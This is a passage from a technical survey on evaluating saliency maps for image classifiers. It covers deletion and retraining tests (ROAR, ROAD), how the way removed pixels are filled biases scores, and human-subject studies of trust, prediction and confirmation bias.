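In the deletion test, a low area under the curve counts as good. The insertion test restores patches to an empty or blurred image in the map's order, so a high area counts as good.

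The area under the deletion curve means little on its own. A network whose class score starts at 0.5 tends to get a lower area than one whose score starts at 0.9, even if its map is no better. It is fairer to compare the area with the one from removing patches in random order, using the same network and images. Even then, an area close to the random one does not always mean that the map is wrong, because no order can beat a random one if the network relies on all patches equally.

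### Damaged images and retraining

The main flaw of the deletion test is that an image with holes is unlike anything the network was trained on. The score may fall because the evidence is gone, or because the holes themselves disrupt the network's prediction.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how much of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed is due to the network's unfamiliarity with the altered images. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen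 such images.

Their remedy, which they call ROAR (remove and retrain), makes this retraining part of the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

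A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking of the pixels. Hooker and colleagues used ROAR to test 18 ways of scoring pixels on three datasets (ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101), which meant training more than a thousand networks. For comparison, they also ranked pixels at random and with a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. Neither ranking depends on the network, so any useful saliency method should beat both.

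| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result against a random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients | One map | No better |
| SmoothGrad | Mean of 15 noisy maps | Worse than the single map it averages |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Mean of the squares of 15 noisy maps | Far better |
| VarGrad | Variance of 15 noisy maps | Far better |

The results were consistent across the three datasets. By this measure, guided backpropagation, despite its crisp outlines, was no better than random selection at finding the informative pixels. Kim and colleagues got a similar result in their own retraining experiment, where guided backpropagation only narrowly beat a random order. On CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that when guided backpropagation or integrated gradients chose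 which pixels to remove, accuracy did not fall until 70% of them were gone.

SmoothGrad-Squared combines what SmoothGrad and VarGrad measure, because the mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half the noisy copies and −3 in the other half, SmoothGrad gives it 0, while the other two methods give it 9. Hooker and colleagues' results suggest that pixels with strongly fluctuating derivatives are often informative, and that averaging the signed derivatives discards this information.

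### The model or the data

Retraining removes the confusion, but it also replaces the network that the maps were supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. Otherwise, either the pixels were unimportant or other pixels contained the same information. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining why a network chose one class over another, concludes that ROAR reveals more about the key features of a dataset than about a particular model.

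Hooker and colleagues justify retraining with an artificial example that shows how the tests with and without it differ. Their data have 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. When they remove the other twelve first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking, a linear model quickly loses accuracy without retraining. With retraining, accuracy holds until they start removing the informative features. They take this as proof that the test without retraining is misleading. But their formula adds one shared disturbance to all 16 features, in different strengths, so the model can use the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel the disturbance in the other four.

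Three features are enough to show this. Let the label be the sign of z, let n be a large random disturbance, and let x₁ = z + n, x₂ = n and x₃ = n. A model that computes

S = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃ = z

is always right. Setting x₂ to zero leaves z + ½n, which ruins its accuracy. A retrained model can use x₁ − x₃ instead and is again always right. The drop without retraining correctly shows that the original model used x₂. The lack of a drop after retraining correctly shows that the label can be predicted without it. Someone who wants to know what a particular model relied on needs the first answer, so a poor ROAR score is not conclusive evidence that a map is unfaithful.

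### What the shape of the holes reveals

Retraining causes another problem, because the new network can learn from the holes left by the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a grey hole on the same side. The retrained network can use the hole's position to classify the image, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

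They describe this leak with mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. With C for the class, M for the pattern of removed pixels and x′ for the image after filling,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which the test is meant to measure. The second term is the information in the pattern of holes. The third term is the part of that information that the filled image doesn't already reveal.

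In the left-or-right example, the remaining pixels contain no information about the class and the holes contain 1 bit. Grey filling leaves the holes visible, so the last term is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for the network to classify every image correctly. If the filling hid the holes completely, the last term would be 1, the total would be 0, and the network could only guess.

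Rong and colleagues report that the leak is significant for popular methods on real images. It could lower guided backpropagation's score in particular, since removing that method's highest-ranked pixels may leave a grey drawing of the object. The leak also helps explain why the ranking of methods often changes when researchers remove the least important pixels first. In that test, methods score better when accuracy stays high, so information in the holes raises a method's score instead of lowering it.

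Rong and colleagues designed their own test, ROAD (remove and debias), to hide which pixels were removed. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a little noise. Where several neighbouring pixels are missing, it solves for all of them together. For example, if a single row has a three-pixel gap between the values 2 and 6, making each missing pixel the mean of its two neighbours gives 3, 4 and 5. The filled images are close enough to ordinary ones that the researchers could skip retraining without significantly changing the results, which cut computation by up to 99%. The rankings also became much more consistent between the two removal orders.

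*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) used ROAD to rank eight saliency methods in four cases involving two datasets and two networks, and the rankings still differed from case to case. A method that ranks first on one model and dataset may therefore do worse on another, even under the same procedure.

### Scattered dots and smooth blobs

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour smooth maps, and that merely blurring a map can improve its score. This is probably because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are so alike. In a row of pixels with the values 5 5 5 5 1 1 1 1, removing every second pixel leaves 5 5 1 1, and the step from bright to dark is still visible. A ranking that instead removes the first four pixels takes out the same number but leaves only 1s, so the step is lost.

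The plain gradient marks scattered pixels. When these are removed, a retrained network can use the pixels in between, and ROAD uses those same pixels to fill in the missing values. Grad-CAM marks whole regions, which are hard to recover by retraining or filling in. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM significantly outperformed most other methods, including integrated gradients.

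"Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation" gives more direct evidence that smoothness contributes to such results. Its detailed maps scored slightly worse than Grad-CAM's, and smoothing them closed the gap. Blurring a map adds no information about the network, but it can bring out regional information the map already contained, as Rao and colleagues found with their grids of photographs. Part of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore be deserved, but a comparison between a smooth map and a speckled one should include a blurred version of the speckled map.

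### A comparison that guided backpropagation wins

Binder and colleagues obtained a very different ranking. They kept the original network, covered regions of the photograph with patches from a blurred copy to keep the images closer to natural ones, and tracked the probability of the class. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This finding prompted their criticism of the randomisation tests.

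This result does not directly contradict ROAR, because the two experiments measure different things. Suppose a network recognises cars mainly by their wheels, and a map marks the wheels. Covering them lowers the original network's score at once, so the map does well in the comparison by Binder and colleagues. In ROAR, the new network can learn to recognise cars by their windows, so accuracy hardly falls and the same map does badly. The experiments also differ in how much they remove at a time. Binder and colleagues used a window of 15 pixels, so their results depended on which regions a map ranked highly and much less on how it ranked single pixels within them.

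Guided backpropagation is better than the plain gradient at finding regions. Its maps of trained networks leave out much of the background, so their highest-ranked regions tend to lie on the object, while the plain gradient's bright dots are spread over the whole picture. If the network's score depends on the object, covering the regions that guided backpropagation marks will lower the score faster than covering those the plain gradient marks.

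A map that ignored the class would have the same advantage. In a photograph of a single dog, a map that always outlines the dog ranks the right regions highest, whichever class the user asks about. The comparison therefore supports using guided backpropagation to find regions that the network needs, but not to explain why the network predicted one breed over another.

### Whether edges alone could earn a good score

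A test that gives an edge detector a good score cannot be measuring faithfulness alone. Blurred filling makes such a score possible. Take the row 1 1 1 1 5 5 5 5 and replace each pixel with the mean of itself and its two neighbours, with the end values continuing on both sides. The result is

1 1 1 2.3 3.7 5 5 5

Blurring changes only the two pixels at the step, because the rest of the image is flat. Replacing any other pixel with its blurred value therefore has no effect. An edge detector ranks those two pixels first, so the image changes only during the first quarter of the removal. If the network responds to the step at all, its score falls immediately and the area under the score curve is small.

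ROAD's filling has a similar effect, because averaging the neighbouring pixels restores flat areas but blurs edges. ROAR's grey filling can have the opposite effect, because the removed edges leave a visible outline that the new network can learn from. A map that highlights edges may therefore score better with blurred filling and worse with grey filling, which could partly explain the disagreement about guided backpropagation.

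It remains unclear how large this part is. The main comparison by Binder and colleagues includes several saliency methods but no edge detector, which is the control needed to settle the question. An edge detector would partly deserve a good score, because convolutional networks do use edges and blurring the photograph removes them. Saliency methods should therefore be judged by how far they beat an edge detector when the removed pixels are filled in the same way.

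### Looks and measured faithfulness

Several papers from 2026 compare how maps look with how they perform when pixels are removed. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition* (Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), the sharper maps did worse. Ahmed and Syfullah trained a small network to recognise 38 hand signs and explained it with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position separately. The Grad-CAM++ maps were tight spots on the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and a little around it.

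| Order of removal | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 |

Ahmed and Syfullah attribute the difference to the network using the whole hand, part of which the tighter maps leave out. They add that when they dimmed each image according to its map, the network's confidence fell by an average of 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. This is weaker evidence, because a map with a small bright spot darkens more of the image than a map with a large one, whatever the network uses. The deletion and insertion scores avoid this problem because they depend only on how the map ranks the pixels, but they may still favour the smoother map for the reasons given above.

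The test covered 200 images, one network and one dataset, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. It concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region, but a random order is a weak baseline, which a program that only located the hand would probably beat too. In five misclassified images, the Grad-CAM maps for the correct sign and the predicted sign both fell on the same hand, so the location of the highlighting did not explain the mistakes.

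Smooth maps can also fail badly. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained networks to sort maps of silicon wafers into eight classes of defect pattern and one class for wafers without a defect. They used Grad-CAM for two convolutional networks and attention rollout for a small vision transformer. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributes. They removed pixels by setting them to zero, the background value.

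| Network and method | Deletion area, map's order | Deletion area, random order |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 |
| ViT-Tiny, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 |

The Grad-CAM maps looked smooth and plausible when drawn over the wafers, but their ranking of the pixels was about as good as a random one. Jia and colleagues found out why when they drew the maps without the wafers underneath. ResNet-18's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, and the wafers showing through had made them look different. The transformer's maps were sparse and less polished, yet the model's confidence collapsed quickly when the pixels they highlighted were removed.

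Jia and colleagues also tried RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and gives most weight to those under which the network stays confident. It found better pixel orders than Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks, scoring 0.091 for ResNet-18 and 0.130 for DenseNet-121. Grad-CAM's poor scores therefore can't be due to the networks relying on all pixels equally.

These figures come from 198 test images and one training run per network. The scores vary so much between images that each average has a standard error of about 0.02, so the small differences between Grad-CAM and the random order are weak evidence that either is better. The wafer maps are also only 64 pixels wide, and the standard versions of both convolutional networks shrink them to a 2 by 2 grid in the last layer. A Grad-CAM map made from that layer can show little more than a quadrant. The result is a reason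 for caution about using Grad-CAM this way, but it doesn't carry over to larger photographs, where the grid is finer.

### How the filling changes the result

When Jia and colleagues filled the removed pixels with blurred values instead of zeros, the transformer's score worsened from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet-18 replaced it as the best model with 0.559. They defend zeros as the natural choice for wafers, since blurring a small cluster of defects may leave enough of it for the network to recognise. That is reasonable, but the transformer's lead still depends on filling the removed pixels with zeros.

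The lead also disappeared on a second dataset, MVTec AD, a set of photographs of industrial products with the defects marked. Of the four networks tested, the transformer had the maps that overlapped most with the defects but also the worst deletion score, 0.770. A map can therefore mark the defect an inspector would look for and still rank pixels poorly by how much they affect the network's output. This part of the study used a single training run, and the transformer was the least accurate of the four networks.

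In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) systematically varied how they removed image patches from the input to a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and no lesion. They compared seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout. Their methods of removing a patch included painting it black, with a value far outside the range of the scans, and excluding it from the transformer's attention, which required no replacement value.

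| Deletion area | Black patches | Excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all the methods scored close to random, probably because the strange values disrupted the network so much that it hardly mattered which patches were blacked out. Excluding patches from attention instead produced clear differences between the methods' scores. A study that used only black patches might have concluded that none of the maps was faithful.

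Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on the filling. Their figures are weaker evidence for this than for the loss of contrast, because the same two methods scored highest with all four fillings they tried, and the differences between those two were within the margins of error. They also report two different scores for another method in the same setting, 0.412 and 0.445, so small gaps deserve little weight. The test set had 116 samples, and the network classified only 57% of them correctly. A faithful map should describe a weak network as accurately as a strong one, but the order of the methods could differ for a better model.

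Poolpol and colleagues also tested how much Grad-CAM's result depends on the class. They averaged its maps for the three classes, using absolute gradients, to get a single map that was the same for every class. The deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, much closer to the 0.512 for removing pixels in random order. For this network, most of Grad-CAM's advantage came from the differences between its maps for different classes. In their example of a malignant scan, most of the methods marked the lesion, although their scores differed widely. A radiologist who checked only whether the lesion was bright could not have told the better maps from the worse ones.

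## Experiments with people who look at the maps

Several groups have tested saliency maps on their intended users. Some experiments ask viewers which map they prefer, or how much they trust a model after seeing its maps. Others measure whether the maps help viewers with a task, such as predicting what a classifier will do or catching its mistakes. The two kinds of experiment can give different results, because people can like a map without learning anything about the model from it.

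### Trust and preference

The longer *Grad-CAM* paper tested trust by asking 54 crowd workers to compare two networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, on photographs of everyday objects from the PASCAL VOC dataset. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. The workers saw a map from each network for the same photograph and rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to 2. Both networks had correctly classified every photograph the workers saw, so the workers could judge the networks only by their maps. They gave VGG-16 an average of 1.00, meaning slightly more reliable, when the maps were made with guided backpropagation, and 1.27 when they were made with Guided Grad-CAM.

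The workers favoured the better network, but the experiment included only one pair of networks. Any consistent difference in how the maps look, such as cleaner lines, could produce the same ratings even if it were unrelated to accuracy. Since guided backpropagation produces detailed images even for a VGG-16 with random weights, a comparison between AlexNet and an untrained VGG-16 would have been a useful control.

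Another experiment in the same paper used questions with right and wrong answers. The researchers chose photographs that contain exactly two kinds of object and made a map for each kind. They asked 43 workers which of the two objects a map showed. The experiment covered 90 pairs of image and class, and each map received nine answers.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 44.44% |
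| DeconvNet | 53.33% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 61.23% |

Viewers who guess will be right about 50% of the time. If a method draws the same picture for both classes and viewers always name the same object, they will also score 50%, because they will be right about one class and wrong about the other. The poor result for guided backpropagation is therefore roughly what one would expect from the mathematics. The paper also notes that DeconvNet did better than guided backpropagation, although its maps are less visually pleasing.

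The researchers measured faithfulness separately, by comparing the maps of 2,510 images with occlusion maps. The average rank correlation was 0.168 for guided backpropagation, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Multiplying Grad-CAM by the crisp outlines from guided backpropagation makes the picture far more detailed but hardly changes its agreement with occlusion.

The paper that introduced *Grad-CAM++* also reports an experiment on trust. Thirteen people with no background in the field saw the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps of 250 ImageNet photographs. They knew the class and picked the map that best described the object. Grad-CAM++ scored 109.69 out of 250 and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the two did about equally well on the remaining third of the images. The paper calls this strong evidence that Grad-CAM++ invokes greater trust in the model. But participants judged how well the maps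 described the object, not whether they trusted the model, so a program that traced the object without using the network would probably have won too.

### Ratings of maps from retrained networks

In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 graduate students to rate plain-gradient maps from three kinds of network. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training, and one had adversarial training with a blurring block near the input. The block blurs each of the feature maps A, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights and adds the result to the originals:

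output = A + mix(blur(A))

The idea comes from an analysis of a model with a single layer, f(x) = H(w · x), where H is a smooth activation function. Its gradient is H′(w · x) × w, so if the image changes from x to x′, the map changes by at most

max|H″| × |w|² × |x′ − x|

The second derivative H″ measures how sharply the function bends. If it is small, similar images get similar maps, and Bhusal and colleagues expected blurring to reduce the bending. The formula only motivates the method, because it covers one layer and a ReLU has a corner where H″ does not exist. On CIFAR-10, moving the block deeper into the network made the maps only slightly less stable, and other blurring filters gave similar results.

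The students all had at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each rated 60 maps, made from 20 images and three networks, in random order and without knowing which network each map came from. They rated, from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end they saw the three networks' maps side by side and chose the easiest to understand. The table compares their answers with the networks' accuracy and the maps' scores in the ROAD removal test, where higher is better.

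| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as most comprehensible | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ROAD score, Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

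The students trusted the adversarially trained networks about 50% more than the ordinary ones, although the former make about twice as many mistakes on normal images. Their trust is partly justified, because adversarial training raised accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images from 9.5% to 67.7%. But the maps the students looked at don't show how a network responds to attacks.

The ROAD scores changed far less than the ratings, and for Fashion-MNIST the adversarially trained network scored slightly below the ordinary one. The students' comments suggest that they were rating the maps' appearance instead. They called the ordinary maps "too noisy", and one praised a map from the blurred network because it "better matches the object".

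A viewer can see the object in the photograph and judge whether a map matches it, but has no independent way to check whether the network used the object. Ratings therefore measure plausibility and readability. These are useful to measure, since a faithful map that nobody can read is of little use, but a high rating is not evidence of faithfulness. The students' preference would be such evidence only if someone had first shown that people prefer the more faithful of two maps, and in this study preference and faithfulness were barely correlated.

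### Predicting what the classifier will do

Someone who understands a classifier should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested people's understanding this way in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their 64 participants, who had a technical background, predicted whether a VGG-16 would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples with the network's answers. Half the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples, but never for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

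The study used maps from LRP, so it did not test the plain gradient or Grad-CAM. Alqaraawi and colleagues chose LRP partly for how its maps look. They had also tried LIME, which marks patches, but most people in their pilot studies preferred LRP because it highlights contours.

Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, and those without maps 55.1%. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Both groups would have done better by always predicting that the network would report the animal. This would have scored 71%, because the network did so in 10 of the 14 photographs, including four that did not contain the animal. Participants might have noticed this strategy from the examples, since the network had reported the animal in nine of every 12.

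The maps had a clearer effect on what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, made up 83.9% of those mentioned by people with maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people without them. People without maps mentioned the background and colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that maps may draw attention away from general properties such as contrast, which can affect the network but have no particular location to highlight.

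A larger study gives the best evidence that maps can help. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 crowd workers and trained them to predict a classifier's choice between two classes:

1. The participants studied example photographs with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps.
2. They predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs, without maps.
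3. They went through this in three sessions, with more examples each time.

Hiding the maps during the test is a good precaution, because a map that merely looks convincing gives no advantage on a new photograph. The measure is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. One control group saw maps of what stands out to the human eye, which do not depend on the classifier. The study used three datasets: huskies and wolves that the classifier told apart by the background, leaves that non-experts find hard to classify, and ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had misclassified. Each group had 30 people after the researchers removed uncooperative participants.

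| Maps shown in training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |

For the huskies and wolves, participants who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted the classifier's answers with 84.1% accuracy in the last session, against 62.9% for those without maps. The control map did not help, so the improvement must have come from information about the classifier in the maps. This is also some evidence of faithfulness, since people could hardly learn to predict the classifier's answers from a map unrelated to it. The plain gradient also helped, despite its noise, raising accuracy in the last session to 73.3%.

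The maps did not help with ImageNet, where participants had to work out when a good classifier fails. This may be because the wolf classifier followed one simple rule that a person can learn from a few pictures, while ordinary mistakes rarely have a common cause. The background is also a large region, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse maps.

Colin and colleagues name SmoothGrad as the most useful method overall, although Grad-CAM has a slightly higher average across the three datasets (1.11 against 1.09). They also found that a method's score on the usual tests of faithfulness did not predict whether it would help people. Measures of a map's complexity, and of how hard it is to tell which feature the map marks, predicted failure better. Poor results with people therefore don't show that a method is unfaithful, because its maps may be faithful but unreadable.

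### Catching mistakes and making better decisions

In many applications, the user sees a prediction and has to decide whether to rely on it. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, studied this decision with 1,058 crowd workers who guessed people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a neural network's guess, and some of those saw a saliency map too. There were three kinds of map: integrated gradients of that network, integrated gradients of another network that had learned to use the background, and random blobs placed away from the face. The network's guesses were the same whichever map was shown, so only the quality of the map changed.

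| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Photograph and network's guess | 8.4 |
| The same, with the correct map | 8.0 |
| The same, with the map of the faulty network | 8.5 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 |

Seeing the network's guess made people more accurate, but no map added a statistically significant improvement. Introducing the network as a teammate named Pat, which revealed nothing about how it worked, reduced the error to 8.0 years, as much as the correct map did. A small benefit from the maps remains possible, because the three maps ranked in the order one would hope for and the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about a year.

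In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), participants had to accept or reject a classifier's label. The researchers left out the plain gradient and integrated gradients after a pilot study, because people found those maps too noisy to use. Grad-CAM was therefore the only gradient-based method in the main experiment, which had 320 lay participants. The classifier, a ResNet-34, had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, and the researchers had altered half of those to fool it. All participants saw the classifier's confidence, and most also saw some kind of explanation.

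| Shown in addition to the confidence | Correct decisions, ImageNet | Correct decisions, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation (searches for the pixels that most raise the class score) | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Outline of the most conspicuous object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The conspicuous-object map comes from a separate program that ignores the classifier. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM, so if the maps helped at all, it may have been by showing where the object was. On ImageNet, three similar photographs were more useful than Grad-CAM. In a small follow-up with 11 experts, the six who saw similar photographs also did better, averaging 76.67%, while the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%.

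The results were more favourable for unaltered ImageNet photographs in their natural proportions, most of which the classifier gets right. Accepting or rejecting its labels by confidence alone was correct in 80.79% of cases. People who saw the confidence were correct in 84.79%, and those who also saw a heatmap were correct in up to 88.77%. However, the conspicuous-object map also improved accuracy. On unaltered dog photographs, people with heatmaps did worse than the automatic rule. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge of breeds.

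*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people can use maps to find the right answer among several. It ran 19 experiments, with 950 participants in total, on four kinds of explanation, of which only Grad-CAM was gradient-based. In the main task, participants saw a photograph and a map for each of four unnamed classes, and picked the class they thought was correct. Many of the photographs were of birds, which few participants could identify themselves. In a related task, they picked the class they thought the network had predicted. Guessing at random would be right 25% of the time in both tasks.

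| Task with Grad-CAM maps | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find the correct class, birds | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| Find the network's prediction, birds | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Find the correct class, ImageNet | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| Find the network's prediction, ImageNet | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, its Grad-CAM maps did not help people find the correct class, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to correct the network's mistakes. But a map is supposed to explain the network, and people identified the network's wrong answer about twice as often as they would have by guessing. The maps therefore gave untrained viewers usable information about the prediction, at least for birds.

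*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on a fine scale, because such ratings vary widely from person to person. This criticism is about explanations that compare parts of an image with stored examples. It applies less to these Grad-CAM results, because they come from people choosing among four options.

In "Debugging Tests for Model Explanations", Adebayo and colleagues tested maps from strictly gradient-based methods. They had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's predictions and maps from one of three methods, then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings for a sound classifier and for two with faults in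 their training data.

| Classifier | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers rejected the classifier with wrong labels most firmly, but they overwhelmingly cited its predictions, not the maps, as their reason. For the classifier that relied on the background, most testers noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected. Their median rating fell by two points with the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, so the maps seem to have helped some of them detect the problem. But the answers varied widely, and some testers still recommended the classifier. In the 2022 study of unknown cues by Adebayo and colleagues, the maps did not help participants in this way.

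### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to give more weight to evidence that agrees with what a person already believes. Most people expect a network to recognise a dog from the pixels that show the dog. If a map outlines the dog, they are likely to take this as proof that the network used those pixels, although a method that outlines every object would have produced the same map.

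How much the outline should count depends on how often it would appear if the belief were false. Suppose a viewer is 70% sure that the network uses the dog, and the method outlines the dog in 95% of cases when that is true. If it does so in only 20% of cases when the network uses something else, seeing the outline should raise the viewer's confidence to

(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%

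If the method outlines the dog in 95% of cases either way, the confidence should stay at 70%. A viewer who becomes more confident in the second case is mistaken, and viewers cannot tell the two cases apart by looking at the map.

The most direct attempt to measure the bias is another task in HIVE. Participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But the task had no group without explanations, so participants may have been just as willing to believe a prediction without a map.

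That alternative is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on AI advice for self-diagnosis that did not involve saliency maps, tries to separate it from confirmation bias. Participants gained confidence when the AI agreed with them but did not lose a comparable amount when it disagreed, which fits confirmation bias. They also often changed their diagnosis after a disagreement, which could be due to automation bias alone.

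The age-guessing experiment did have a group without maps, and its results don't fit a simple account of confirmation bias. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. If maps that agree with expectations create trust, maps that highlight the wall behind a person should reduce it. But none of the maps changed trust significantly, and participants rated even the random ones 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the correct ones. For some people, the prediction confirmed their belief and the map hardly mattered. One participant noted that the network had done a poor job of finding the face but went along with it because the ages sounded about right.

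The experiment on accepting labels gives mixed evidence. On altered photographs of dogs, people who saw a heatmap or similar photographs tended to agree with the classifier's wrong labels more than people who saw only its confidence, which supports the idea that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. But participants who saw the conspicuous-object map tended to reject labels more often than the others. This map is meant to mark the main object, so if a good outline were enough to create trust, these participants should have accepted more labels. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the participants rejected more because the map did not depend on the prediction.

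Among the quality testers who judged the classifier without a defect, 30% of those who saw the plain gradient and 40% of those who saw SmoothGrad said one of their reasons was that the map highlighted what they expected. So some people do judge a map by whether it matches their expectations. This helped the testers with the classifier that relied on the background, because its maps didn't match what they expected. It would not help with a method that outlines the dog regardless of what the classifier uses. None of these experiments ran a direct test, which would show people guided backpropagation maps from a trained and an untrained network, include a group that sees no maps, and compare how much people trust each network.

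## What looking at maps has found and missed in practice

In the experiments so far, researchers mostly chose the fault in advance or knew the right answer. Someone who inspects a working classifier usually doesn't know whether it has a fault. Saliency maps have exposed real faults in this situation, but in the best-documented cases the evidence came from both the map and a second test.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

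In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers use to compare such classifiers. One was a deep convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that collects statistics about small patches in eight areas of the image and feeds them to a linear model. They recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier, so the test scores gave no reason to suspect either one.

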